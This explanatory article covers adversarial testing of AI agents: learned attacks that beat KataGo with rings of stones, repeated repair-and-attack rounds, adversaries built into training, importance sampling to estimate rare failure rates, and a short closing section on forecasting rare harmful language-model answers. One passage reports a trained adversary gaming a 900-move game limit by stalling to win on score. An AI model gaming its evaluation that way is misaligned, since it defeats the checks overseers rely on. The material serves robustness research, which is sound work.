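A person could learn the attack, which shows that it is a general strategy and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or a pattern of stones that people can't see. A general strategy is more useful to a developer, who can describe the flaw in words and construct new test positions by hand. Pelrine also had only black-box access. The researchers point out that an attacker could develop an attack on an open program and use it on a closed one, and a tester could do the same.

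### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mostly exchanges information with its immediate neighbours. Such a network could naturally count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. A stone that receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own passes a count of four to the west. This works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, however, the counts can keep going round, so the network adds the same liberties repeatedly and rates the ring as very safe when the ring is about to be captured.

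Wu's best evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the group inside is still surrounded. Small rings cause no trouble because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings in danger of capture arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play did little to train the network to use a better method. He was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right.

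Wang and colleagues examined the network's internal activations and found evidence consistent with this explanation. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions across the whole board. These channels showed nothing unusual when the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone. A developer could therefore start looking for the error in these channels, although it may begin in an earlier layer.

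The convolutional part of the explanation has since become less convincing. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. Cyclic attacks beat it too. KataGo may still fail because it double counts, but convolution can't be the general cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because an agent that only plays opponents of equal strength may have little reason to explore unusual positions. This fits the other half of Wu's account, that dangerous rings were too rare in the training games.

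The pass attack probably has a similar cause. After KataGo's final move, the adversary's value head predicted the outcome almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions. KataGo had probably trained on too few of them.

### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a very similar method. Their adversary also trains against a frozen opponent and uses that opponent's policy in its tree search. They wanted to measure exploitability in any two-player game, including games with hidden information. In poker, the search uses the opponent's policy to work out which cards the opponent probably holds. If a king and a jack are equally likely at first, and the opponent always raises with a king but only a third of the time with a jack, then a king is three times as likely as a jack after a raise. This calculation is exact, but the list of possible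 hidden hands must fit in memory.

Earlier work on poker used a shallow search with hand-written rules for judging positions, and its results depended heavily on the settings. For one fixed policy, the estimated gain ranged from −867 to 46 thousandths of a standard bet per hand, depending on which bet sizes the search considered. A learned value function removes the need for rules specific to poker.

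The method also works when a tester can see only the opponent's moves. The tester can train a second network to imitate the opponent and use that network in the search instead. A poor imitation makes the adversary weaker, but the adversary's gains in games against the real opponent are still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

In Go, according to Wang and colleagues, this method won 90% of games against a private copy of AlphaZero playing without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. AlphaZero is the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo adapted. At 800 visits, the copy could be anywhere from a top-300 human player to slightly superhuman, depending on which programs Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Their own attack worked on KataGo when it was undoubtedly superhuman. Because KataGo is public, other people could also reproduce the attack and work out what was going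 wrong.

The same calculation works for KataGo. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and each player takes black half the time, the value of the game is 0. The cyclic-adversary's 97.3% win rate gives it an average of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 points a game, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. As in chess, the amount of computation the attack took, in this case years of processor time, is more informative than this number.

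Methods that need less computation may find some of the same flaws. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, criticises both of these attacks for relying on computationally intensive search and training. Its own method, MADRID, searches directly for situations in which an agent does badly, without training an adversary. In Go, the equivalent would be to search for board positions that KataGo plays badly. Wang and colleagues built one by hand. Black can always win from it by following a simple rule, but KataGo lost 40% of the time when it played black against itself. However, a real opponent may never be able to bring such a position about, whereas an adversarial policy has to reach the positions it exploits through legal play.

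### What years of public use had missed

KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it to practise against and to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before. They conclude that learned attacks may be an important way to find weaknesses that are otherwise hard to discover. The KataGo attack is strong evidence for this, because the researchers did not know about the problem with rings until their adversary exploited it.

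Ordinary use was a poor test because large rings are rare. Wu estimates that a notable case comes up in top professional play, and makes the Go news, only every few years, which is too seldom for anyone to notice a pattern in how programs handle it. More users would mostly have added games without dangerous rings.

Go programmers knew of other weaknesses and had fixed several by hand. For example, networks are bad at reading "ladders", long chases across the board that beginners learn early. KataGo uses ordinary code to work out ladders and gives the network the results. Fixes like this are effective, but programmers can write them only once they know about the weakness.

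Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and there are reasons to think so. In Go, one misjudged group can decide a game that the program was winning by a hundred points, while a single local error would do less damage in many other tasks. The programs that share the flaw were also trained in much the same way, so their failures are not independent evidence about AI systems in general. The chess adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained found no exploit for the later versions of its opponent, though possibly because of limitations in the adversary.

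Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings for achieving robustness. The programs far surpass humans, the adversary has a limited set of legal moves, and the game is adversarial by nature, so playing well and resisting attack shouldn't conflict. Agents trained by self-play have also failed in games unlike Go, such as simulated wrestling and the cooking game that Lauffer and colleagues used. The flaw seems to have more to do with self-play than with Go, although the adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo doesn't indicate how often an adversary would beat another system.

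Go programs may stand out more for how easy they are to test than for how vulnerable they are. The simulator is the real game, the rules decide every result, and a tester can play a million practice games without risk to anyone. But even after Wang and colleagues had found the flaw and could describe it in plain words, KataGo's developers could not easily remove it.

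## Repairing KataGo and attacking it again

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's creator, began training the program on positions from the cyclic attack. Researchers attacked the repaired networks, Wu trained KataGo on positions from the new attacks, and the researchers attacked again. This all happened in public, so KataGo is a good example of what happens when a developer uses an adversary to find a flaw, fixes it and retests.

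Wu's repair changed only the starting positions of some self-play games. Self-play hardly ever produces a large ring of stones in danger of capture, so Wu had KataGo start a few games from positions that already contained one. KataGo played both sides from there, and the network learned from whether the ring survived. KataGo already used custom starting positions to learn some openings that self-play neglects. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written ring positions at first. Go players online then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged. Wu added these too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

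The repair worked against the original cyclic adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped sharply after several hundred million more training steps, and later KataGo networks stopped losing to it.

### Attacks on the repaired networks

Software engineers call it a regression test when they rerun an old test on a new version. If the researchers had only rerun the original adversary, they would have concluded that the repair had succeeded. Instead they let adversaries continue learning against each repaired network, with these results:

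| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
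| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The percentages in the last column include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The original adversary is listed at 10%, rather than the 14% Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took more compute.

A tester who keeps old adversaries needs much less compute for each new test. The adversary that beat the May 2023 network took 1,155 V100 days of training on top of the original's 2,223. Another 1,098 V100 days turned it into the "continuous" adversary. For the May 2024 network, the researchers went back to the May 2023 adversary and trained it for only 293 more V100 days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. Tseng and colleagues think the "continuous" adversary took longer because its curriculum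 was long and it happened to settle on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve, so the shorter training doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to attack.

That adversary nearly always builds the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original varied it more. The researchers suspect the repair left fewer weaknesses to exploit. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the "continuous" and "gift" adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the "continuous" adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the "gift" adversary lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. The "big" adversary then beat the same network by building a larger, oblong ring.

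Kellin Pelrine, who had earlier beaten KataGo with the original attack, learned the new ones too. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the "continuous" adversary successfully against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games from the project, shows that Pelrine won by making a threat elsewhere that hid the danger to the ring. The "big" attack was much easier to copy and worked on the third try, with KataGo using 4,096 visits. So after more than a year of repairs, a person could still learn to exploit the flaw without a computer's help during the game.

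Tseng and colleagues also had to correct a mistake that other testers could easily make. They had trained their adversaries against KataGo with its usual training settings, which make it much weaker than its normal settings do, so the adversaries won more often in training than in the final tests. They fixed this by training with settings closer to those used in the tests.

### The gift attack

The "gift" adversary found a flaw unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues wanted it to explore, so they started its training from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the ring attack.

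The attack depends on a rule called superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but superko forbids it here because it would recreate an earlier position. The adversary's surrounding group, which had been dead, now has enough secure space to live. In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning reached 98% by move 24, but it lost by making this mistake twice, at moves 344 and 366.

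KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. But Wu found that changing the superko rule made no difference to the network's raw predictions in these positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' LessWrong summary of the project, Wu suggests that the network has overgeneralised. The same shape comes up in ordinary games, where the stones are usually played in a different order and the gift does no harm. The rule almost never changes which move is best, so learning the exception would have done little to improve the network's predictions in training.

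This flaw is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it fairly easily. The adversary's win rate falls steeply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack when KataGo used one visit, but not when it used 256 or 512.

During training, this adversary also exploited a flaw in the test. The researchers ended any game that reached 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag games out, and 59% of them reached the limit. This could have won it games that it would have lost if play had continued. The researchers began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced their share to 22%. They then penalized reaching the limit more than the heaviest possible ordinary defeat, and the stalling stopped.

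### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair used only a small part of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more determined effort would work by running nine rounds of attack and defence, starting from the June 2022 network and the original adversary.

In each round, the researchers first trained KataGo, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won most of its games or used up its budget. This method doesn't require anyone to write positions by hand, but KataGo needs more games to learn the same thing.

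The defence was quick and took little compute. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely won every game, even though the adversary played a strategy that any competent amateur could defeat.

Finding new attacks took far more compute than defending against them. The nine defences took 282 V100 days in total and the nine attacks 5,114, or about 18 times as much. The ratio is still about 15 without the ninth adversary, which was used only to test the final version of KataGo. The attacks probably took longer because KataGo only had to learn to counter a strategy that it met in every adversary game, while the adversary had to discover a new strategy by trial and error. The researchers think they could have saved 420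 V100 days in the fourth round by starting the adversary against a version of KataGo that used very little search.

After all this, the ninth adversary still beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions, as an outsider would have to:

- The "atari" adversary started from the same early version as the "gift" adversary. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after 1,401 V100 days in total, but only 4% at 4,096.
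- The "stall" adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and needed just 211 more days. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

All of these adversaries, including the nine from the main experiment, won by capturing rings. Their attacks differ little to a human player, and an amateur could stop any of them. Most fail if the defender captures the group inside the ring in time. The "atari" attack works only if KataGo fills the last liberty of its own ring, so KataGo could stop it by playing elsewhere, for example by capturing one of the many stones the adversary leaves exposed.

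In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the adversary did badly against the KataGo it had trained to beat, as long as KataGo used at least 16 visits. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds might well have concluded the flaw was gone. But the ninth adversary later beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, even when they searched a lot. The researchers therefore think those three adversaries had got stuck in training. An adversary's progress is generally hard to predict, since the original adversary's breakthrough against deep search also came late and suddenly.

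The nine rounds also made KataGo slightly worse at ordinary Go. The June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final version at 4,096 visits, although both play far better than any human. Wu has to consider this loss of strength more carefully than the researchers did, because most people use KataGo to study ordinary games.

### Changing the kind of network

As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which they trained by self-play for 563 V100 GPU-days. With 65,536 visits per move, the program reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

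The original cyclic adversary had never played a transformer, but it won 2.5% of games against one at 512 visits. After 409 more V100 days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This extra training took nearly three-quarters as much compute as training the transformer had. The attacks on KataGo took a much smaller share of their target's training compute, partly because KataGo had trained for so long.

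The researchers also built a ring position by hand on a small 11 × 11 board. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With more self-play, the transformer became stronger at Go but also more vulnerable to the original adversary.

The transformer's one loss to a professional came largely from a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. The researchers did not have positions from that opening to train their transformer on. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, and adding such positions to the training eventually fixed it, so training on chosen positions can evidently fix a narrow enough weakness.

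Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two kinds of network by placing transformer layers between convolutional ones. They trained this hybrid and a purely convolutional network on a million games by strong human players. On 24 games from the original attack, the hybrid lowered what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement, but it was measured on a fixed set of games, and KataGo also learned to handle the original attack while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

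### How much harder the attacks became

Tseng and colleagues define a measure of how hard a policy is to attack. Suppose the adversary may use no more computation per move than the policy π that it attacks. The training-compute robustness of π at level *p* is then

*R*ₚ(π) = the least training compute that produces an adversary which beats π in at least a fraction 1 − *p* of games.

Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on *R*ₚ(π). At the 50% level, the bound is never higher than the resources used to train π, because an attacker could repeat that training and win half the games.

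The "big" adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, so the May 2024 network's robustness at the 50% level is at most 3,671 V100 days. That bound is about 65% higher than the June 2022 network's 2,223 days, but KataGo's own training compute nearly doubled over the same period, so the bound fell from 10% to 9% of that compute. The true robustness of both networks could be much lower, so these numbers don't prove that the repair made KataGo more robust.

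The nine-round experiment provides better evidence of progress. After 750 V100 days of training, the original adversary won 65% of games against the unrepaired network at 4,096 visits. The "atari" adversary won only 4% against the final network at that setting, after 1,401 V100 days. With little search, however, the final network was no harder to attack. The "atari" adversary took 500 V100 days to win more than 60% of games at 256 visits, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired network.

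Search also became a better defence against some attacks. The researchers compared how much extra search KataGo needs to beat an adversary with how much it needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The "gift" and "atari" adversaries lose their advantage fairly quickly by this measure. KataGo needs more extra search to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries than to beat its copy.

### Why the repairs did not generalise

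Wu and the researchers largely agree about what happened. In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that ring positions differ in many ways at once, such as the size of the ring, whether it encloses secure space of its own, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has, so the number of combinations is enormous. Self-play explores such combinations fairly well in ordinary positions, but little of what the network learns there carries over to rings. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two of the many flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and keep exploiting them, since it has no incentive to find others.

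If that is right, a trained adversary shows the developer some failures but not all of them. The results from Tseng and colleagues fit this account. The team tested successive versions of KataGo from the nine rounds against the "continuous" adversary, which none of them had faced in training. KataGo resisted it better after each of the first four rounds but did not improve further in later ones. Training on some ring attacks therefore gives limited protection against others.

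In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because the training data will always lack some combination of a large enough ring and unusual details. People can often grasp the idea after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

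Whether the repair succeeded depends on how somebody uses KataGo. A player who reviews ordinary games with it will rarely see a large ring, and the repair handles most that do occur. An opponent who wants to beat KataGo can look for the remaining cases, and Tseng and colleagues judge the program by those. They want a Go program that avoids blunders a human could easily correct and that nobody can reliably beat with an adversary trained with little compute. None of their three defences achieved either goal.

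They are more hopeful than Wu that enough examples might solve the problem. Stopping any fixed attack takes little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might stop them all. Developers would need to find varied attacks with much less compute, since finding attacks took nearly all the compute in the nine rounds. The plateau after the fourth round is a reason for doubt, although all nine adversaries descended from one another and may have been too similar.

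### Putting adversaries inside training

A developer could also train adversaries alongside the system from the beginning instead of waiting until it is strong. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, which reached the highest rank of human play in the strategy game *StarCraft II* in 2019. It trained its main agents together with "exploiters", which had to find weaknesses but did not need to play well in general. Some exploiters trained against the current main agents and others against a growing population of past agents. Copies of the exploiters joined this population, so the main agents had to keep beating them. DeepMind also reset exploiters from time to time so that they would look for new weaknesses.

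In a related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the developer keeps a population of policies and repeatedly works out the best mixture of them, trains a best response to that mixture and adds the response to the population. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can remove every weakness. If the population contains only rock, the best response is paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three, the best mixture plays each a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit, so the process stops.

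In Go, each new policy would only approximate a best response, and training it would take a lot of compute. Each adversary in the nine rounds took an average of 568 V100 days to train, and several failed to beat the network they attacked. The nine rounds were already similar to PSRO, because KataGo kept learning from games against all the earlier adversaries. The main difference is that KataGo had years of self-play training before it played the first adversary. A network that had trained on positions with rings from the start might have learned a better way to evaluate them.

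Tseng and colleagues recommend trying PSRO and the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, but they tested neither. DeepNash learns to approximate play that no opponent can exploit, even though Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than Go's. In Czempin and Gleave's small games, training against 80 opponents only about doubled the training an adversary needed, so a population of opponents does not guarantee robustness.

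An agent may be weak against a particular opponent only in a particular environment. MAESTRO, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, therefore chooses the opponent and the environment together during training.

A developer who includes exploiters in training would still need new adversaries for the final test. The last KataGo of the nine rounds beat the first eight adversaries, all of which had helped to train it or its predecessors, but the new "atari" and "stall" adversaries could still beat it.

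### The networks since 2024

There appears to be no published adversarial test of any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, although the program has changed considerably. In May 2024 the KataGo project released the first in a series of larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because their software would have needed extra work to run it. KataGo's training site lists a still larger network from outside contributors in April 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the project has also released transformer networks. The company says that these networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for rings.

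KataGo's developers rate new networks by having them play other KataGo networks, and have used more than two million games to do so. They warn on their site that this may inflate the ratings slightly. Such games can show that a network is stronger, but they rarely contain the positions that adversaries exploit. A proper retest would require training a new adversary. Judging by the attack on the May 2024 network, that could take a few hundred V100 GPU-days.

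## Estimating how often a driving or walking agent fails

The attacks on KataGo show that it can fail, but not how often it will misjudge a position in ordinary use. That may not matter much for a Go program, but a company that wants to sell a self-driving car needs to know its failure rate over a stated distribution of situations, such as the roads the car will drive on. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed how an adversary can help estimate this rate with far fewer runs than random testing needs.

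### The limit of random testing

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, it passes all of *n* random runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures in *n* runs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below a target ε, the tester needs about 3/ε runs without a failure. Stopping at 1/ε runs leaves weak evidence, since an agent that fails at rate ε would pass them all about 37% of the time.

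To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about a RAND Corporation study. That study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, so test-driving alone cannot show that such cars are safe.

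A contributor to a system safety mailing list objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that this calculation considers only a car's mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and the miles only have to add to the confidence they already have. This is a fair point, but it means that confidence depends more on the earlier evidence, much of which comes from simulation, where the same arithmetic applies.

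For example, the simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. That is more episodes than the researchers used to train it. Measuring the failure rate takes even more, because an estimate based on *k* failures typically has a relative error of about 1/√*k*. Estimating the rate to within about 10% therefore requires about 100 falls, or 11 million episodes.

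### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Each run uses a new, randomly shaped track, and the agent fails if the car hits a wall. The other controls a simulated humanoid that only has to stay standing. Each run starts in a random standing pose, and the agent fails if the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 metres. The researchers took these poses from runs in which another agent had stayed upright, so that it was possible to keep standing from each one.

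Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the agent fails when it starts from *x*. Runs are partly random, so this can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A tester who knew *f* would find a failure fastest by running the agent repeatedly from the start where *f* is highest. But the tester would need to see many failures to learn *f*, and the finished agent hardly ever fails.

Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often, and the training program has already run them. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the failure predictor, on records from the agent's training. They left out records from the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often. The predictor estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions, the version of the agent and the amount of random noise in its actions. Training the predictor requires no new runs of the agent, and took about five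 minutes for driving and about an hour for the humanoid.

The predictor can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. Suppose that *f* is the product of two numbers, one for how hard the start is and one for how weak the version is. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples of hard starts, so the predictor learns to recognise them sooner. Its estimate of how weak the final version is may be far off, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same amount, so the starts are still ranked in the same order.

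To find a failure, the tester draws 1,000 random starts, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and runs the agent only from the one the predictor rates as most dangerous. The tester repeats this with new starts until the agent fails.

### Turning failures into a failure rate

The agent fails unusually often in such a search because the starts are unusually hard. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, corrects for this. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a start *x* in the stated distribution, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the tester chooses it. After *n* runs, the estimated failure rate is

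*P̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *W*ₜ *C*ₜ, where *W*ₜ = *p*(*X*ₜ)/*q*(*X*ₜ).

*X*ₜ is the start of run *t*, and *C*ₜ is 1 if that run fails and 0 if it passes. A failure from a start that the tester chooses ten times too often thus counts for a tenth. On average, each run contributes

Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

which is the true failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the tester sometimes chooses every start from which the agent can fail. A poor choice of *q* doesn't change this average but can make individual estimates very unreliable.

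The variance of the estimate depends on *q* only through the sum Σ *p*(*x*)² *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is smallest when

*q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) · √*f*(*x*).

If every start carries some risk, choosing starts in proportion to *f* rather than its square root is no more accurate than random testing, because putting *q* = *p* · *f* (suitably scaled) into the sum gives exactly the same variance. The tester would see many more failures, but easy starts would get so few runs that an occasional failure there would carry a huge weight.

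To sample from this distribution, the tester draws a random start and keeps it with probability √*f*(*x*), using the predictor's estimate of *f*, and otherwise draws again. Discarded starts take almost no compute because the tester never runs the agent from them.

Suppose that an agent fails with probability 0.01 from 1% of starts and with probability 0.000001 from the rest:

| | Hard starts | Easy starts |
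|---|---|---|
| Share in the stated distribution | 1% | 99% |
| Probability of failure | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Share × square root of that probability | 0.00100 | 0.00099 |
| Best share of the tests | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0199 | 1.99 |

The true failure rate is about 0.000101, so random testing finds a failure about once every 9,900 runs. The best scheme splits the tests about evenly and finds one about every 200 runs. If 2,000 tests produce ten failures, all from hard starts, the estimate is 10 × 0.0199/2,000, or about 0.0001, very close to the true rate.

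The method finds failures about 50 times as often as random testing, but it reduces the number of runs needed for the same accuracy by a factor of only about 26. It uses half its runs on easy starting conditions, which almost never lead to failures, to guard against a large error in the estimated failure rate.

### What the method saved in 2018

The researchers compared random testing with tests guided by the predictor. The first two rows below show medians over five agents of each kind. For the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

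| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Guided runs to find a failure | 5 | 33 |
| Random runs to estimate the rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Guided runs to estimate the rate | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, guided search needed 198 times fewer runs to find a failure in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate took 14 times fewer runs in driving and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. Total time fell by a smaller factor because the predictor also had to be trained. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random testing and a little over an hour with the predictor, including its training.

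A method that needs less computation is to replay the starts that made the agent fail during training. This typically produced a fall after about 10,000 runs, much sooner than random testing. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle every recorded start, so the replays revealed no failures even though it could still fail from other starts. Regression tests can miss new failures in the same way, as the attacks on the repaired KataGo networks showed.

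The predictor also helped to choose which version of an agent to release. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, which left no way to rank those 36. The guided tests found a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

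To check the estimates, the researchers measured the true failure rates by running 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. The estimates agreed with these rates, which is good evidence that the method works for these two agents. A developer testing in a slow simulator or with a real car couldn't run enough episodes to repeat this check, and would have to trust that the predictor hadn't missed any failures.

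### When strong and weak versions fail differently

The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same situations as earlier versions did. Suppose the agent in the worked example also has a new weakness that affects one start in a thousand. The agent fails from those starts 10% of the time, but the predictor rates them as easy. The true failure rate is now about 0.0002, twice what it was.

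Only about 0.05% of the tests begin from the affected starts, half as many as under random testing. In 2,000 tests there would be about one such run, so nine times out of ten the tester would see no failure of the new kind and would report a rate of about 0.0001. In the other cases, a single failure with a weight of 1.99 would raise the estimate to about 0.0011, more than five times the true rate. The average over many repetitions would still be correct, but a tester usually has just one estimate. That estimate would most likely be half the true rate, and nothing in the results would suggest a problem.

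Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger but give reasons to worry less about it. A predictor that learns from weak agents tends to overestimate risk, and the one for the humanoid also assigns higher risk to starting conditions unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of runs, and using the random result if it includes several failures. This limits how much worse the method can be than random testing, but it wouldn't reveal the new weakness in the example, where another 2,000 random runs would produce 0.4 failures on average.

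Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the method on an agent that learns to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. They found that the predictor's quality varied a lot depending on how the agent's training had gone. An agent can get worse before it gets better, and its old failures may then poorly predict its current ones. Limiting how much the policy changed at each training step had little effect.

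They therefore also fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian mixture, directly to the recorded failures and drew new starts from it. A tester can add failures from real-world data or an expert's knowledge to this model and update it whenever a test finds another failure. These are the average numbers of runs each method needed to find a failure:

| What varied between runs | Random | Predictor | Mixture | Both combined |
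|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
| Speed and a patch of road with different friction | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

The predictor did well in both cases despite the variation. The mixture did badly in the simpler case, and the researchers explain that the mixture performs poorly when the failures recorded in training are far from those of the finished agent. However, they only searched for failures. Estimating a failure rate requires covering all the important kinds of failure, and finding one kind quickly doesn't show that a method covers the rest.

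The example from Go is more worrying because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as it got stronger. Records from its weaker versions would have understated the stronger versions' vulnerability.

### A truck that passed 2,000 random tests

Most research on finding rare driving failures has tested simple driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. The planner chooses paths by a hierarchy of rules and is not a neural network, but the adversaries were neural networks that added errors to the truck's estimate of the position of a car cutting in ahead of it.

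In 2,000 simulations with random errors, which took 26 hours, the truck never hit the car. By the 3/*n* rule, its collision rate under those errors was probably below 0.15%. The researchers then trained two adversaries for 1,000 episodes each and evaluated them on 300 more. One used adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the adversary for collisions and for likely disturbances. It caused collisions in 94.6% of episodes, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. The other was a diffusion model, a type of generative network. It caused collisions in 3.1% of episodes, at about 52 cents per collision, but its errors were much more probable and more varied.

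Neither percentage is a failure rate, because the researchers didn't weight the collisions by how likely the errors were. Weighting them would still not have given a real truck's collision rate, because the researchers set the size of the errors from a safety requirement that any acceptable sensor must meet, and a real sensor should do better. The number of failures also depends on which collisions the oracle counts. Four of the diffusion model's nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, so five count against the planner.

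### Rare failures of language models

Language models answer so many questions that even very rare failures happen often. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day. A developer may test a model on only a few thousand questions before release.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test set to forecast the risk from a much larger set of questions. They measured each question's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model answers it in the harmful way under study. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds, they found that −log *Q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*. For example, if *Q*(100) is 10^−8 and *Q*(1,000) is 10^−4, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in *n*, so *Q*(10,000) should be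 about 10^−2. Forecasts for 90,000 questions based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the tests on misuse. But the method fits a line to the ten riskiest questions in the test set, and it assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as those in the set.

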